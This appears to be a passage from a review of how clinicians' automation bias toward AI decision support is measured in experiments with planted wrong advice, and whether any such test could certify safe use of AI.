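# Automation bias in clinicians and trainees: how it is measured, and whether any test can certify safe use of AI

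## What automation bias is, and what a test of safe AI use has to show

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves, so that the user follows wrong advice or overlooks problems the system fails to flag. In medicine the advice usually comes from clinical decision support, a loose term for software that helps with decisions about individual patients. It may be an alert that two drugs interact, a computer's reading of an electrocardiogram (the tracing of the heart's electrical activity), a box around a suspicious patch on a mammogram, or a diagnosis from a large language model. People generally do better with such help than without it, but when the advice is wrong or a needed warning doesn't appear, automation bias can lead clinicians to make mistakes they might have avoided on their own.

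A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the system. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, produced both in a single task. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients on simulated software. Each patient's list of requested medicines included one that was dangerous for that patient. In a third of the scenarios the software gave no alerts at all, and in another third it correctly flagged the dangerous medicine. In the rest, the researchers had it miss the dangerous medicine and flag a safe one. Students could check a standard drug reference at any point.

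Without alerts, the students let the dangerous medicine through in 49.1% of scenarios. A correct alert brought that down to 8.3%. When the alert was missing from software that otherwise gave alerts, the figure rose to 77.8%, and this is the omission error. The commission error showed up with the safe medicine, which students withheld in 7.4% of scenarios without alerts and in 64.3% after a false alarm. (The name is a little awkward here, since the "commission" consists in not giving a patient a drug they need. What matters is that the student complied with a wrong signal.)

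The 49.1% is the unaided baseline, meaning how the same or comparable people perform on the same cases without advice. Many of these students would have missed the danger anyway, so the missing alert accounts for the difference between 49.1% and 77.8%, which is 28.7 percentage points. The rates are also specific to this design, which used inexperienced prescribers, no real patients, and faulty alerts in half of the scenarios that had alerts. Commission errors do affect real patients, though. *Black Box Warning* (2023), an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. Unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners followed in 10% of cases.

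### From the cockpit to the clinic

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Much of the early evidence came from simulated flight, and the results were never very uniform. In the doctoral thesis *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard (2012) describes one aviation study with 55% omission errors and no commission errors, and two by Skitka's group in which commission errors were more common than omission errors.

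The most influential explanation of automation bias comes from Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which covered experiments on both automation bias and complacency. Researchers had mostly treated the two as separate subjects, but the review argued that they overlap and that attention is central to both. A person with several things to do shifts attention away from the task that a machine seems to be handling. This is sensible while the machine works, but it leaves the person with little attention for the evidence that would reveal a failure. The account also helps explain an observation from human-factors research, reported by Lyell and colleagues, that some people look at all the information they need to catch the error and still follow the wrong advice. They evidently look at the information without thinking enough about it. Parasuraman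 and Manzey found the bias in novices and experts, in individuals and teams, and concluded that it "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

That last conclusion is too strong for the literature as a whole. Goddard cites work in which training helped people recognise a system's errors, especially commission errors, as well as the study by Mosier's group in which training made no difference. It seems safer to say that nobody had found a form of training that worked reliably.

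The standard reference for medicine is *Automation bias*, the systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011). Later papers cite its estimate that wrong advice increased the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Goddard's thesis explains how that figure was calculated. Out of 13,821 papers, 74 studies met the criteria, and only four of those were similar enough to pool. Three concerned the reading of electrocardiograms with or without a computer's interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in drug-infusion orders for children, some computer-generated and some handwritten. People with the faulty computer output decided wrongly on 231 of 427 occasions (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for people without it. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

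The 26% is a relative increase, equivalent to about 12 more wrong decisions per hundred. It comes mostly from studies of one task, published from 1995 to 2009, and the nurses' study was more a comparison of two order formats than of advice with no advice. The figure is decent evidence that the effect exists in healthcare, but a poor guide to how large it is for a radiologist or a language-model user today.

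Another measure, which Goddard considers cleaner, is how often people who already had the right answer abandon it after consulting the system. In four studies without control groups, this happened in 6 to 11% of cases. In one of them, the share of clinicians' answers that were correct rose from 29% to 50% after they used the system, but in 7% of cases they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Both changes occurred among the same clinicians in the same sitting, so a rise in average accuracy does not rule out automation bias.

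### Complacency, trust, anchoring and deskilling

Complacency is too little monitoring of a system that the user assumes to be working. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019), clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has been generally reliable, when they are handling several tasks and when they are at the end of a shift. Researchers disagree about where complacency stops and automation bias starts. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, separate them by the kind of failure, with wrong advice triggering automation bias and missing advice exposing complacency. Under that definition, most omission errors would not count as automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey count both kinds of error as automation bias, as do Lyell and colleagues. Their convention is more useful for patients,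 because a cancer that nobody flagged is as dangerous as a wrong diagnosis. *MDEF-AI* (2026), a framework for evaluating clinical AI, has a separate term, "AI Omission Trust", for the habit of taking a low risk score or the absence of an alert as active reassurance.

Automation bias shows in people's behaviour, which can differ from their attitude of trust. In a pilot experiment with mostly nurses, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations than in the right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. Perhaps the advice looked plausible enough, or checking it was too much work. Asking only about trust would not have revealed the problem. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a scoping review, similarly notes that people's stated confidence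 can stay the same while their reliance on a system changes.

Anchoring is the pull of whatever a person sees first on their later judgement. A referral letter with a confident diagnosis can produce it as well as an algorithm can. An AI suggestion will often act as an anchor if it arrives before the clinician has formed a view. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes poor reliance as a pattern in which the output anchors the clinician's judgement and the clinician settles any disagreement by deferring to the system. People may also trust advice more because it comes from a machine. Goddard describes an experiment in which participants were predisposed to trust an automated aid over a human one. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to present the same wrong advice under a human label and under a machine label.

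Deskilling is the loss of unaided ability over time, and it appears when the AI is switched off, as in a study of colonoscopy. Automation bias occurs only when the AI is on and wrong. A clinician can have either problem without the other, although one who has lost skill is presumably less able to check the AI's advice. Trainees may never acquire the skill at all. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, imagine a resident who receives the fracture classification and the fixation plan from software and becomes good at verifying answers without learning to produce them. They propose a periodic "AI-off" assessment, which would detect deskilling but not automation bias, because a candidate without AI has no wrong advice to follow.

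### Why distrust is not safe either

A clinician who ignored the computer would never follow its wrong advice, but would also miss correct advice that could help patients. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which Sánchez summarises, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. A radiologist who dismissed the system's findings on principle would lose at least part of that gain.

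Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Under-reliance is common among specialists. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper and colleagues, 2025) compared dermatologists' decisions before and after they saw an AI's advice. Dermatologists who were initially right kept their answer 85.6% of the time when the AI was wrong (487 of 569 cases), but those who were initially wrong switched to the AI's correct answer only 10% of the time (139 of 1,384). These doctors would do very well on a test made up entirely of wrong advice, even though they got almost no benefit from the system. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), a study of Barrett's oesophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer), found that examiners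 disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases, and that experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust them. Some of this reluctance may be learned. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025) points to alert fatigue, in which clinicians learn to ignore warnings that are frequent and unspecific.

Suppose that a doctor working alone is right in 80 of 100 cases, that the AI is right in 90, and that their mistakes are unrelated. In 18 cases only the AI is right, in 8 only the doctor is right, and in 2 both are wrong. A doctor who rejects all the AI's advice gets 80 cases right. Accepting all of it raises that to 90, but introduces 8 errors that the doctor would not have made alone. A doctor who could always tell good advice from bad would get 98 right.

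Nobody will be that good, but the example shows what safe use consists of. A safe user accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice, case by case, which is called appropriate reliance. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* (2026), which develops a test for decision-makers in organisations, uses as its criterion whether a person's reliance changes with the quality of the recommendation, not whether their trust is high. A test of safe use therefore needs both right and wrong advice, because a candidate could pass a test with only one of them by always accepting the advice or always rejecting it.

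### Knowing about AI and resisting its mistakes

AI literacy is the knowledge, skills and attitudes needed to understand, judge and use AI. Definitions differ between instruments, but most people would expect an AI-literate doctor to know roughly how a model learns from data, why it may do worse on patients unlike those it learned from, and that a language model can invent a reference. A doctor who knows all this may still miss the model's mistakes.

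The evidence so far points the other way. Sánchez's review includes a trial in which physicians with AI-literacy training were still misled when the model's advice was wrong. Because all the physicians were trained, the trial cannot show how much the training helped, only that it was not enough. Before their prescribing study began, Lyell and colleagues told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference. The students had the reference available but still followed nearly two-thirds of the false alarms.

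Part of the reason is that a doctor who knows a model errs in one case out of ten still doesn't know whether it has erred in this one. Judging that takes clinical knowledge, attention and usually some time, and a doctor who knows nothing about machine learning may well have all three. Goddard's review found some support for this, since more experienced physicians may be more likely to recognise wrong advice. Language models probably widen the gap between knowing that a model makes errors and recognising one. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (2026) notes that their output comes with its own explanation, and that a fluent explanation can make weak reasoning seem more credible.

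Vaishya and Vaish propose testing surgical trainees' AI literacy separately from their ability to accept good recommendations and challenge bad ones. They would test the first with a structured knowledge examination and the second with scenarios in which the AI and an expert disagree. Their reasoning comes from Miller's pyramid, a standard scheme in medical education that runs from "knows" and "knows how" up through "shows how" to "does". A written exam can test the lower levels. "Shows how" calls for something like an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), where candidates pass through timed stations and examiners score what they observe. "Does" means behaviour at work. The proposal is an editorial and includes no data on whether such assessments work.

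### What a score has to prove

A self-report scale is a questionnaire on which people rate their own knowledge, skill or attitudes, for instance by agreeing or disagreeing that they can tell when an AI tool is wrong. A performance test scores what people do or know. Self-report is a weak measure of automation bias because someone who followed a wrong suggestion without noticing cannot report having done so. A performance test avoids this problem by using planted errors, which are mistakes that researchers or examiners put into the AI advice to see whether the candidate catches them.

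The resulting score is meaningful only if it is reliable, which means it would stay much the same with other cases, raters or occasions. In an examination with five planted errors and a pass mark of four, a doctor who catches 80% of such errors in the long run would fail about one time in four by chance. A doctor who catches only half would pass nearly one time in five.

Validity evidence is evidence that a test score supports a particular use, so the same test can have enough evidence for one purpose and far too little for another. A teacher might plant an error in a seminar case to start a discussion, and if the score misjudges a student, the teacher can correct that in the next class. Certification is a formal decision, based on an assessment, that a person meets a stated standard. When it controls who may practise, a wrong pass exposes patients to harm and a wrong fail keeps a competent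 doctor from working. To justify using a test this way, an examining body would need to show that its cases resemble clinical work, that the pass mark separates safer from less safe users of AI, and that people who catch planted errors in an examination, where they have reason to expect them, also catch real errors in routine practice.

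## How reliance on AI advice is turned into a score

Most reliance scores come from one procedure. A person looks at a case and records an answer without help, then sees the AI's advice and either keeps or changes the answer. The researchers know the correct answer, so they can tell whether the first answer, the advice, and the final answer were each right. The procedure comes from older psychological research on how people use human advisers.

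Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned those three facts into a pair of indices that many researchers now use. Their own experiment had nothing to do with medicine. Two hundred people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, 16 reviews each, first alone and then after seeing a program's verdict. Three yes-or-no facts give eight possible combinations. In half of them the first answer and the advice agree, and Schemmer and colleagues leave those cases out. Someone who thought "fake", saw "fake" from the program and stayed with "fake" may have relied on the program or on their own judgement, and the record can't show which. That leaves the cases of disagreement:

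| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

A score that leaves out cases where the person and the AI agree misses the harm when both are wrong. The advice then confirms a mistake that the person might otherwise have reconsidered, and in a clinic that could mean a needed test is never ordered. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing schemes for classifying reliance. An older scheme counts the confirmed mistake as over-reliance, Schemmer's excludes it, and a third labels it "detrimental reliance". Over-reliance rates from two papers can therefore measure different things. Twenty of the 22 experiments used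 laypeople or crowd workers, so most of the experience with these measures comes from people with no professional stake in the answer.

### What is lost without a first answer

Some experiments show the advice from the start. This is closer to much clinical software, where the alert or marked image is already there when the doctor opens the case. But researchers then can't count changes of mind, because they don't know what the doctor would have answered alone. They can still compute how often people are right when the advice is right and when it is wrong. If they also have an unaided baseline, they can estimate how much the advice changed the results, but only for the group as a whole. For instance, the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues shows how much harm the missing alerts did overall, but not which students would have caught the danger without the software. Without a first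 answer or a baseline, researchers can measure only how often people's final answers agreed with wrong advice, and that count includes people who would have made the same mistake anyway.

Other designs let people choose whether to ask for advice. They probably ask about the cases they find hard, so comparing cases with and without advice is misleading. A low rate of following wrong advice may also just mean that the person seldom asked.

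Chatbots add a further problem because the user helps to shape the advice. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, undergraduates answered alone, then consulted ChatGPT and could ask up to two follow-up questions before answering again. The study counted the last explicit recommendation in the conversation as the advice. A student who challenged a wrong answer until the model corrected it would therefore be recorded as having received correct advice, although that student arguably showed the skill that a test of safe use should reward.

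Asking for a first answer also affects how people respond to the advice, because it makes them work through the case before the AI can influence them. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing" (designs that make people think before they accept advice) among the interventions that have improved reliance. A compulsory first answer looks like a mild version of this. If so, the two-step procedure will tend to understate automation bias in settings where the advice comes first.

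### The measures and their formulas

The simplest measure needs no first answer:

Accuracy when advice is wrong = right final answers on wrong-advice cases ÷ all wrong-advice cases

A low value can mean that the advice misled people or that they already didn't know the answer. The study of undergraduates has this weakness even though it recorded first answers. Its main figure, 62.4% acceptance of wrong advice, includes every final answer that matched a wrong recommendation, even if the student had chosen that answer before seeing the advice.

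The harmful switch rate comes closer to measuring automation bias. A harmful switch is a change from a right first answer to a wrong one after wrong advice. Researchers divide the number of harmful switches by different totals. In the experiment in Goddard's thesis, 26 British general practitioners each wrote prescriptions for 20 invented cases, with right advice on 70% of them and wrong advice on 30%. They made 27 harmful switches, which is 5.2% of all 520 cases, or 17.3% of the 156 cases with wrong advice. But a harmful switch is possible only when the doctor's first answer is right. The doctors were right at first in 50.4% of all cases, and the study assigned wrong advice at random, so they were probably right at first in about 79 of the 156. Dividing by 79 gives an estimated rate of about 34%.

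So the same 27 events give rates from 5% to 34%. Goddard compares the lowest figure with the 6 to 11% found in earlier studies, but notes that those studies did not report how reliable their systems were. Without that information, readers can infer little from the comparison about which doctors were more prone to the bias.

Schemmer and colleagues use the narrowest denominator and add a matching index for right advice:

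Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ wrong-advice cases with a right first answer

Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected ÷ right-advice cases with a wrong first answer

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each. One minus relative self-reliance is the version of the harmful switch rate with the narrowest denominator. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of advice from language models, divides relative AI reliance by that harmful switch rate. A result below 1 means that people switched to wrong advice at a higher rate than they switched to right advice.

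The drawback is that few cases count toward the score. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians made 736 decisions, but the physician was right at first and the model wrong in only 48 of them. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of the 48, a relative self-reliance of 64.6% (95% confidence interval 51.0% to 78.4%). Forty-eight cases is about one per physician, which may be enough to describe the group but not to grade individual physicians.

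All these measures also depend on someone being able to sort answers into right and wrong. Goddard let the doctors write their prescriptions freely, as they would at work, and then had to decide how to mark an answer that gave a suitable drug but no dose. Three clinical experts re-marked a sample of 20 answers and reached 85% raw agreement, or 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is fairly good, but a different marker might not count some of the 27 harmful switches as harmful.

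When the answer is a number, such as a dose or a percentage risk, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of stroke at 10%, the AI puts it at 30%, and the doctor settles on 15%. The doctor has moved 5 of the 20 percentage points toward the advice, so the weight is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. If the first estimate equals the advice, the weight is undefined. The formula leaves out the true risk, so a weight of 0.25 may be too much or too little, depending on whether the doctor or the AI was closer to it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* treats any positive weight as reliance, so a doctor who moves from 10% to 11% is counted the same as one who moves to 30%.

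### Two trainees with the same score

Suppose two trainees each work through 20 cases, and the AI's advice is right on 14 and wrong on 6. Both trainees answer 9 of the 14 correctly when unaided. On the 6 cases with wrong advice, trainee A answers 5 correctly when unaided and trainee B answers 3.

After seeing the advice, A corrects 4 of 5 initial errors where the advice is right, but keeps only 3 of 5 initial right answers where the advice is wrong. B corrects 1 of 5 initial errors where the advice is right, and keeps all 3 initial right answers where it is wrong. Neither changes a right answer when the advice matches it, and neither reaches the right answer when both their initial answer and the advice are wrong.

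| Measure | Trainee A | Trainee B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | 14/20 (70%) | 12/20 (60%) |
| Accuracy when advice is wrong | 3/6 (50%) | 3/6 (50%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 3/5 (60%) | 3/3 (100%) |
| Relative AI reliance | 4/5 (80%) | 1/5 (20%) |
| Total accuracy with advice | 16/20 (80%) | 13/20 (65%) |

An examiner who looked only at the wrong-advice cases would give both trainees 50%, and that single number can't distinguish automation bias from ignorance. A knew the answer in two of the three failed cases but abandoned it for the AI's advice, which is automation bias. B didn't know the answer in any of the three, so the advice didn't displace a right answer. A may need practice in holding on to a sound judgement, while B needs to learn more medicine and to take more notice of the AI.

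A has the higher total accuracy but is also the more over-reliant of the two, so total accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. Because most of the advice was right, A's readiness to accept it corrected four mistakes and caused two. With the same habits, A would do better with the advice than alone only if the AI was right in more than about 54% of cases. Whether the advice is worth having also depends on the patients, because total accuracy gives a missed cancer the same weight as a missed rash.

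B's 100% for self-reliance is also somewhat suspect. It comes from three cases, and someone who never changes an answer always scores 100%. B changed an answer only once in eight disagreements with the AI.

### Telling good advice from bad

Signal-detection theory offers a way to separate good judgement about advice from plain stubbornness. Psychologists use it for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise, where one observer may see better than another or may simply be quicker to report a signal. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to people who disagree with an AI. Accepting right advice is a hit, and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. The hit rate is then the same as relative AI reliance, and the false-alarm rate is one minus relative self-reliance. Two further numbers follow:

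d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The number d′ measures discrimination and is zero when someone accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The number c measures a person's general tendency to accept advice (negative values) or reject it (positive values).

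Trainee A, with 80% hits and 40% false alarms, has a d′ of about 1.09 and a c of about −0.29. B has no false alarms, and z has no finite value at 0%. A common repair is to add half a case to each count and one case to each total. With that correction for both trainees, d′ is about 0.88 for A and 0.48 for B, and c is −0.23 for A and 0.91 for B. So B's perfect self-reliance reflects a strong reluctance to change, and there is no sign that B was better at recognising bad advice. (With so few cases, the gap in d′ could easily be chance.)

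In the hotel-review experiment, the same check suggests that participants who saw the program's verdict without an explanation had almost no ability to tell right advice from wrong. They switched in 29.6% of the cases where switching would have corrected them and in 28.1% of the cases where it made them wrong. Schemmer and colleagues take their relative self-reliance of 72% as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice, but it seems mostly to reflect that they stayed with their first answer. By the same rough estimate as before, Goddard's doctors were similar, correcting about 38% of their errors when the advice was right and giving up about 34% of their right answers when it was wrong. Goddard also concluded that they distinguished good advice from bad no better than chance.

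A combined score can rise even when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised an overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of cases) as without (40.0%), and the study found no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. If most of the advice is right, people can raise a combined score just by accepting more of it.

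Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, four of them medical. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its right advice 34% of the time and resisted its wrong advice 80% of the time. These rates correspond to a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly 0.6, meaning that people had some ability to tell right advice from wrong but were markedly reluctant to accept advice. The AI was right in 77% of cases, and Berger and colleagues conclude that people were too poor at telling right advice from wrong and also took too little advice.

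A negative c does not by itself show automation bias, because leaning towards the AI's advice is the better policy when the AI is more accurate than the person. Schemmer and colleagues discuss an extreme case from earlier work, in which a machine is right 99% of the time and a person 50%. If the machine's errors follow no pattern that a person could recognise, the person should always accept its advice. A planted error is therefore a fair test only if the case contains something that would let a competent clinician find it, since catching it would otherwise be a matter of luck.

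### Why omission errors are seldom measured

The measures so far all require advice that the person can accept or reject, but in an omission error the person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. Asking for an answer before showing the system's output doesn't help much, because it prompts the person to look for the problem before the missing flag can influence them.

Measuring omissions requires a setup like the prescribing experiment's, with a real danger in every case, software that sometimes fails to warn of it, and a baseline without alerts. The researchers calculated that they needed 120 students to reliably detect even a difference of 25 percentage points, and each student met only three cases with a missing alert. The result is a sound estimate for the group, but an individual score doesn't show whether a student who missed a danger relied on the lack of an alert or never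 knew about the danger.

How much people check gives some further evidence of reliance. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that participants spent a smaller share of their time viewing drug information when they had decision support, and that less checking was associated with more prescribing errors when the support was wrong. Assessors can therefore use a log of what someone opened to spot a risky habit, even on cases where the software was right. But people can open the right page and still miss the relevant information, so measuring checking can't replace counting errors.

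Some fields have not yet measured commission errors. *Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopic Ultrasonography for Gastrointestinal Subepithelial Lesions*, a review of AI for growths beneath the lining of the gut, found no study designed to test whether wrong advice can lead a clinician to change a correct reading. Studies in this field mostly compare accuracy before and after AI assistance.

### How errors, feedback and warnings change the score

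Researchers who want to study errors need enough of them, so they usually plant far more than a useful product would make. The hotel-review program was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues selected reviews so that half of its verdicts were wrong. This changes the results even if people behave in exactly the same way. Berger and colleagues give a formula for total accuracy, in which H is the person's unaided accuracy and M is the AI's:

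Total accuracy = H × M + H × (1 − M) × (1 − false-alarm rate) + (1 − H) × M × hit rate

The formula's three terms cover the cases where the person and the AI are both right, where the person rightly keeps their own answer, and where the person rightly switches to the AI's. The formula assumes that the person's errors and the AI's are unrelated and that people don't change their minds when the AI agrees with them. For the participants without explanations, it gives an accuracy of about 54% when half the advice is right, which is close to what they scored. With the program's normal accuracy of 86%, the same habits would give about 65%. Someone who accepted every verdict would go from 50% to 86%, so this policy would work better than the participants' habits with the real program, even though it looks reckless in the experiment.

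People probably behave differently depending on how often the AI is wrong. A clinician who checks every case will find it hard to stay alert if only one in a hundred contains an error, whereas checking soon turns up errors if the AI is wrong half the time. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes failures as particularly hard to detect when a system is highly reliable, and *MDEF-AI* describes automation bias as most pronounced when the system has been accurate before and time is short. Both are conceptual papers that draw on earlier research. If they are right, experiments in which 30% or 50% of the advice is wrong will make people look more vigilant than they would be with a good product.

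One partial remedy is to build participants' trust by starting with correct suggestions. In a mammography experiment that Sánchez describes, the AI's first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. This design reproduces the trust found in real use, but its errors are more common, and Sánchez cautions against applying the figures directly to practice.

Feedback affects reliance because it shows people how good the AI is. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) cites evidence that describing a system as accurate increases reliance, up to a point, but that seeing it give right advice has a stronger effect. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* describes an experiment in which people lost confidence in an AI after watching it make a mistake, even though it performed much better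 than humans. So if a test reveals the answer after each case, an early planted error can make candidates more suspicious for the rest of the session, and the order of the cases affects the score. Schemmer and colleagues avoided most of this problem by giving feedback on two practice reviews and none on the 16 scored ones.

A general warning, like the one given to the students in the prescribing experiment, may do little to stop people accepting wrong advice, but prompts tied to each decision may help more. In the study of undergraduates, some participants had to answer three questions before giving their final answer, including what would make them reject the recommendation. They accepted wrong advice 39.7% of the time, compared with 62.4% without the questions, and spent about 18 seconds longer on each task.

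The size of that effect is doubtful because the study's averages are inconsistent. About a third of ChatGPT's recommendations were wrong. If students who weren't given the questions accepted 62.4% of the wrong recommendations and still reached the reported final accuracy of 72.4%, they must have agreed with ChatGPT on at least 80% of tasks, but the paper reports 59%. The direction of the effect is still plausible, so an examination that asks candidates to justify each decision to accept or reject advice may record better judgement than the same people would show on a ward where nobody asks them to.

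## Experiments with wrong advice on images and patient classifications

Medical images suit experiments with planted errors because researchers can attach any advice to an image whose correct reading they already know. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists graded each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and saw suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions actually came from the simulation described earlier, which gave 10 correct suggestions and then 40 more, 12 of them wrong.

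When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones were correct on 19.8% of mammograms, the moderately experienced on 24.8% and the very experienced on 45.5%.

Nobody in the experiment read mammograms without suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. Sánchez describes the result as a fall from 80% to 20%, but the 80% is how well the inexperienced radiologists did with the correct answer on the screen. The 60-point gap therefore combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, and the data can't show how much each contributed. If the radiologists would have scored 50% alone, right suggestions added about 30 points and wrong ones took away about 30. If they would have scored 70% alone, right suggestions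 added about 10 points and wrong ones took away about 50.

The missing baseline also makes the effect of experience hard to interpret. Very experienced radiologists may have resisted the suggestions better, or they may just have been better at grading mammograms. A separate index of bias suggests they did resist better, at least when the suggestions were too high. Inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0 on this index, compared with 2.4 and 1.2 for the two more experienced groups.

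In an eye-tracking study of breast screening, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts, as Sánchez reports. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% alone and 39% with the AI. The eye movements suggest how these omission errors arose. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers looked less often and for less time when the AI had missed the cancer. This fits the theory that people move their attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. The 32-point drop is a rough figure, though, because the study had only ten readers and a test set full of errors.

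### Advice from a machine and advice from a colleague

The mammography experiment does not show whether the radiologists would also have followed advice from a person. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested this by giving the same advice under two labels. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant saw eight X-rays with a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants read that it came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist called Dr. S. Johnson.

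Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI, but they were no better at rejecting it when it was wrong. The label made no clear difference to the other physicians' decisions either. Whatever the supposed source, accuracy was lower with wrong advice than with right advice, by about 40 percentage points among radiologists and 38 among the other physicians. In this task at least, apparent automation bias may therefore be a readiness to follow any advice that sounds expert.

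Participants either agreed with the suggested diagnosis or rejected it and typed in another. In scoring accuracy, Gaube and colleagues counted every rejection of wrong advice as a correct diagnosis, even if the physician's alternative was also wrong. The score therefore measures acceptance of advice more than diagnostic skill. This experiment has no unaided baseline either.

Gaube and colleagues also classed 27.5% of the radiologists as susceptible because they got both wrong-advice cases wrong, while 28.3% rejected the wrong advice both times. Two cases per radiologist are too few to show that these groups are different kinds of doctor. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of rejecting each piece of wrong advice, 25% would accept both and 25% would reject both, close to the observed results.

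The gap between results with right and wrong advice also depended on the case. It was large for two X-rays that tested known blind spots, such as the area behind the heart and the tops of the lungs. A test that planted errors in those two X-rays would make the same doctor look more gullible than a test that planted them in easier cases.

### Explanations and withheld predictions

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians (physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants) written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They assessed two cases without AI, as a baseline, and then six with it. A standard model advised on three of the six, and a model with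 a deliberate systematic bias advised on the other three.

Without a model's advice, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgements. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5). According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, accuracy fell mainly because clinicians diagnosed diseases that the patients did not have. At these rates, the loss on one patient with biased advice cancels the gain on about four patients with standard advice.

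About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, an image showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. The biased model had relied on areas unrelated to the disease, and Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the predictions. With explanations, the biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points. The improvement of 2.3 points over the biased predictions alone could be chance, since its confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The interval is also consistent with explanations having removed more than half of the harm, but not all of it.

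Explanations can also make advice more persuasive than it should be. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) describe a 2023 study in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

If people can't be relied on to reject wrong predictions, another option is to hide those predictions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians and similar patients. One group saw all the model's predictions. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few right ones. The results below, including the baseline, cover only the conditions for which the system would withhold a prediction. Using the same subset for the baseline matters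 because patients a model gets wrong may also be harder for people.

| Treatment decisions | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
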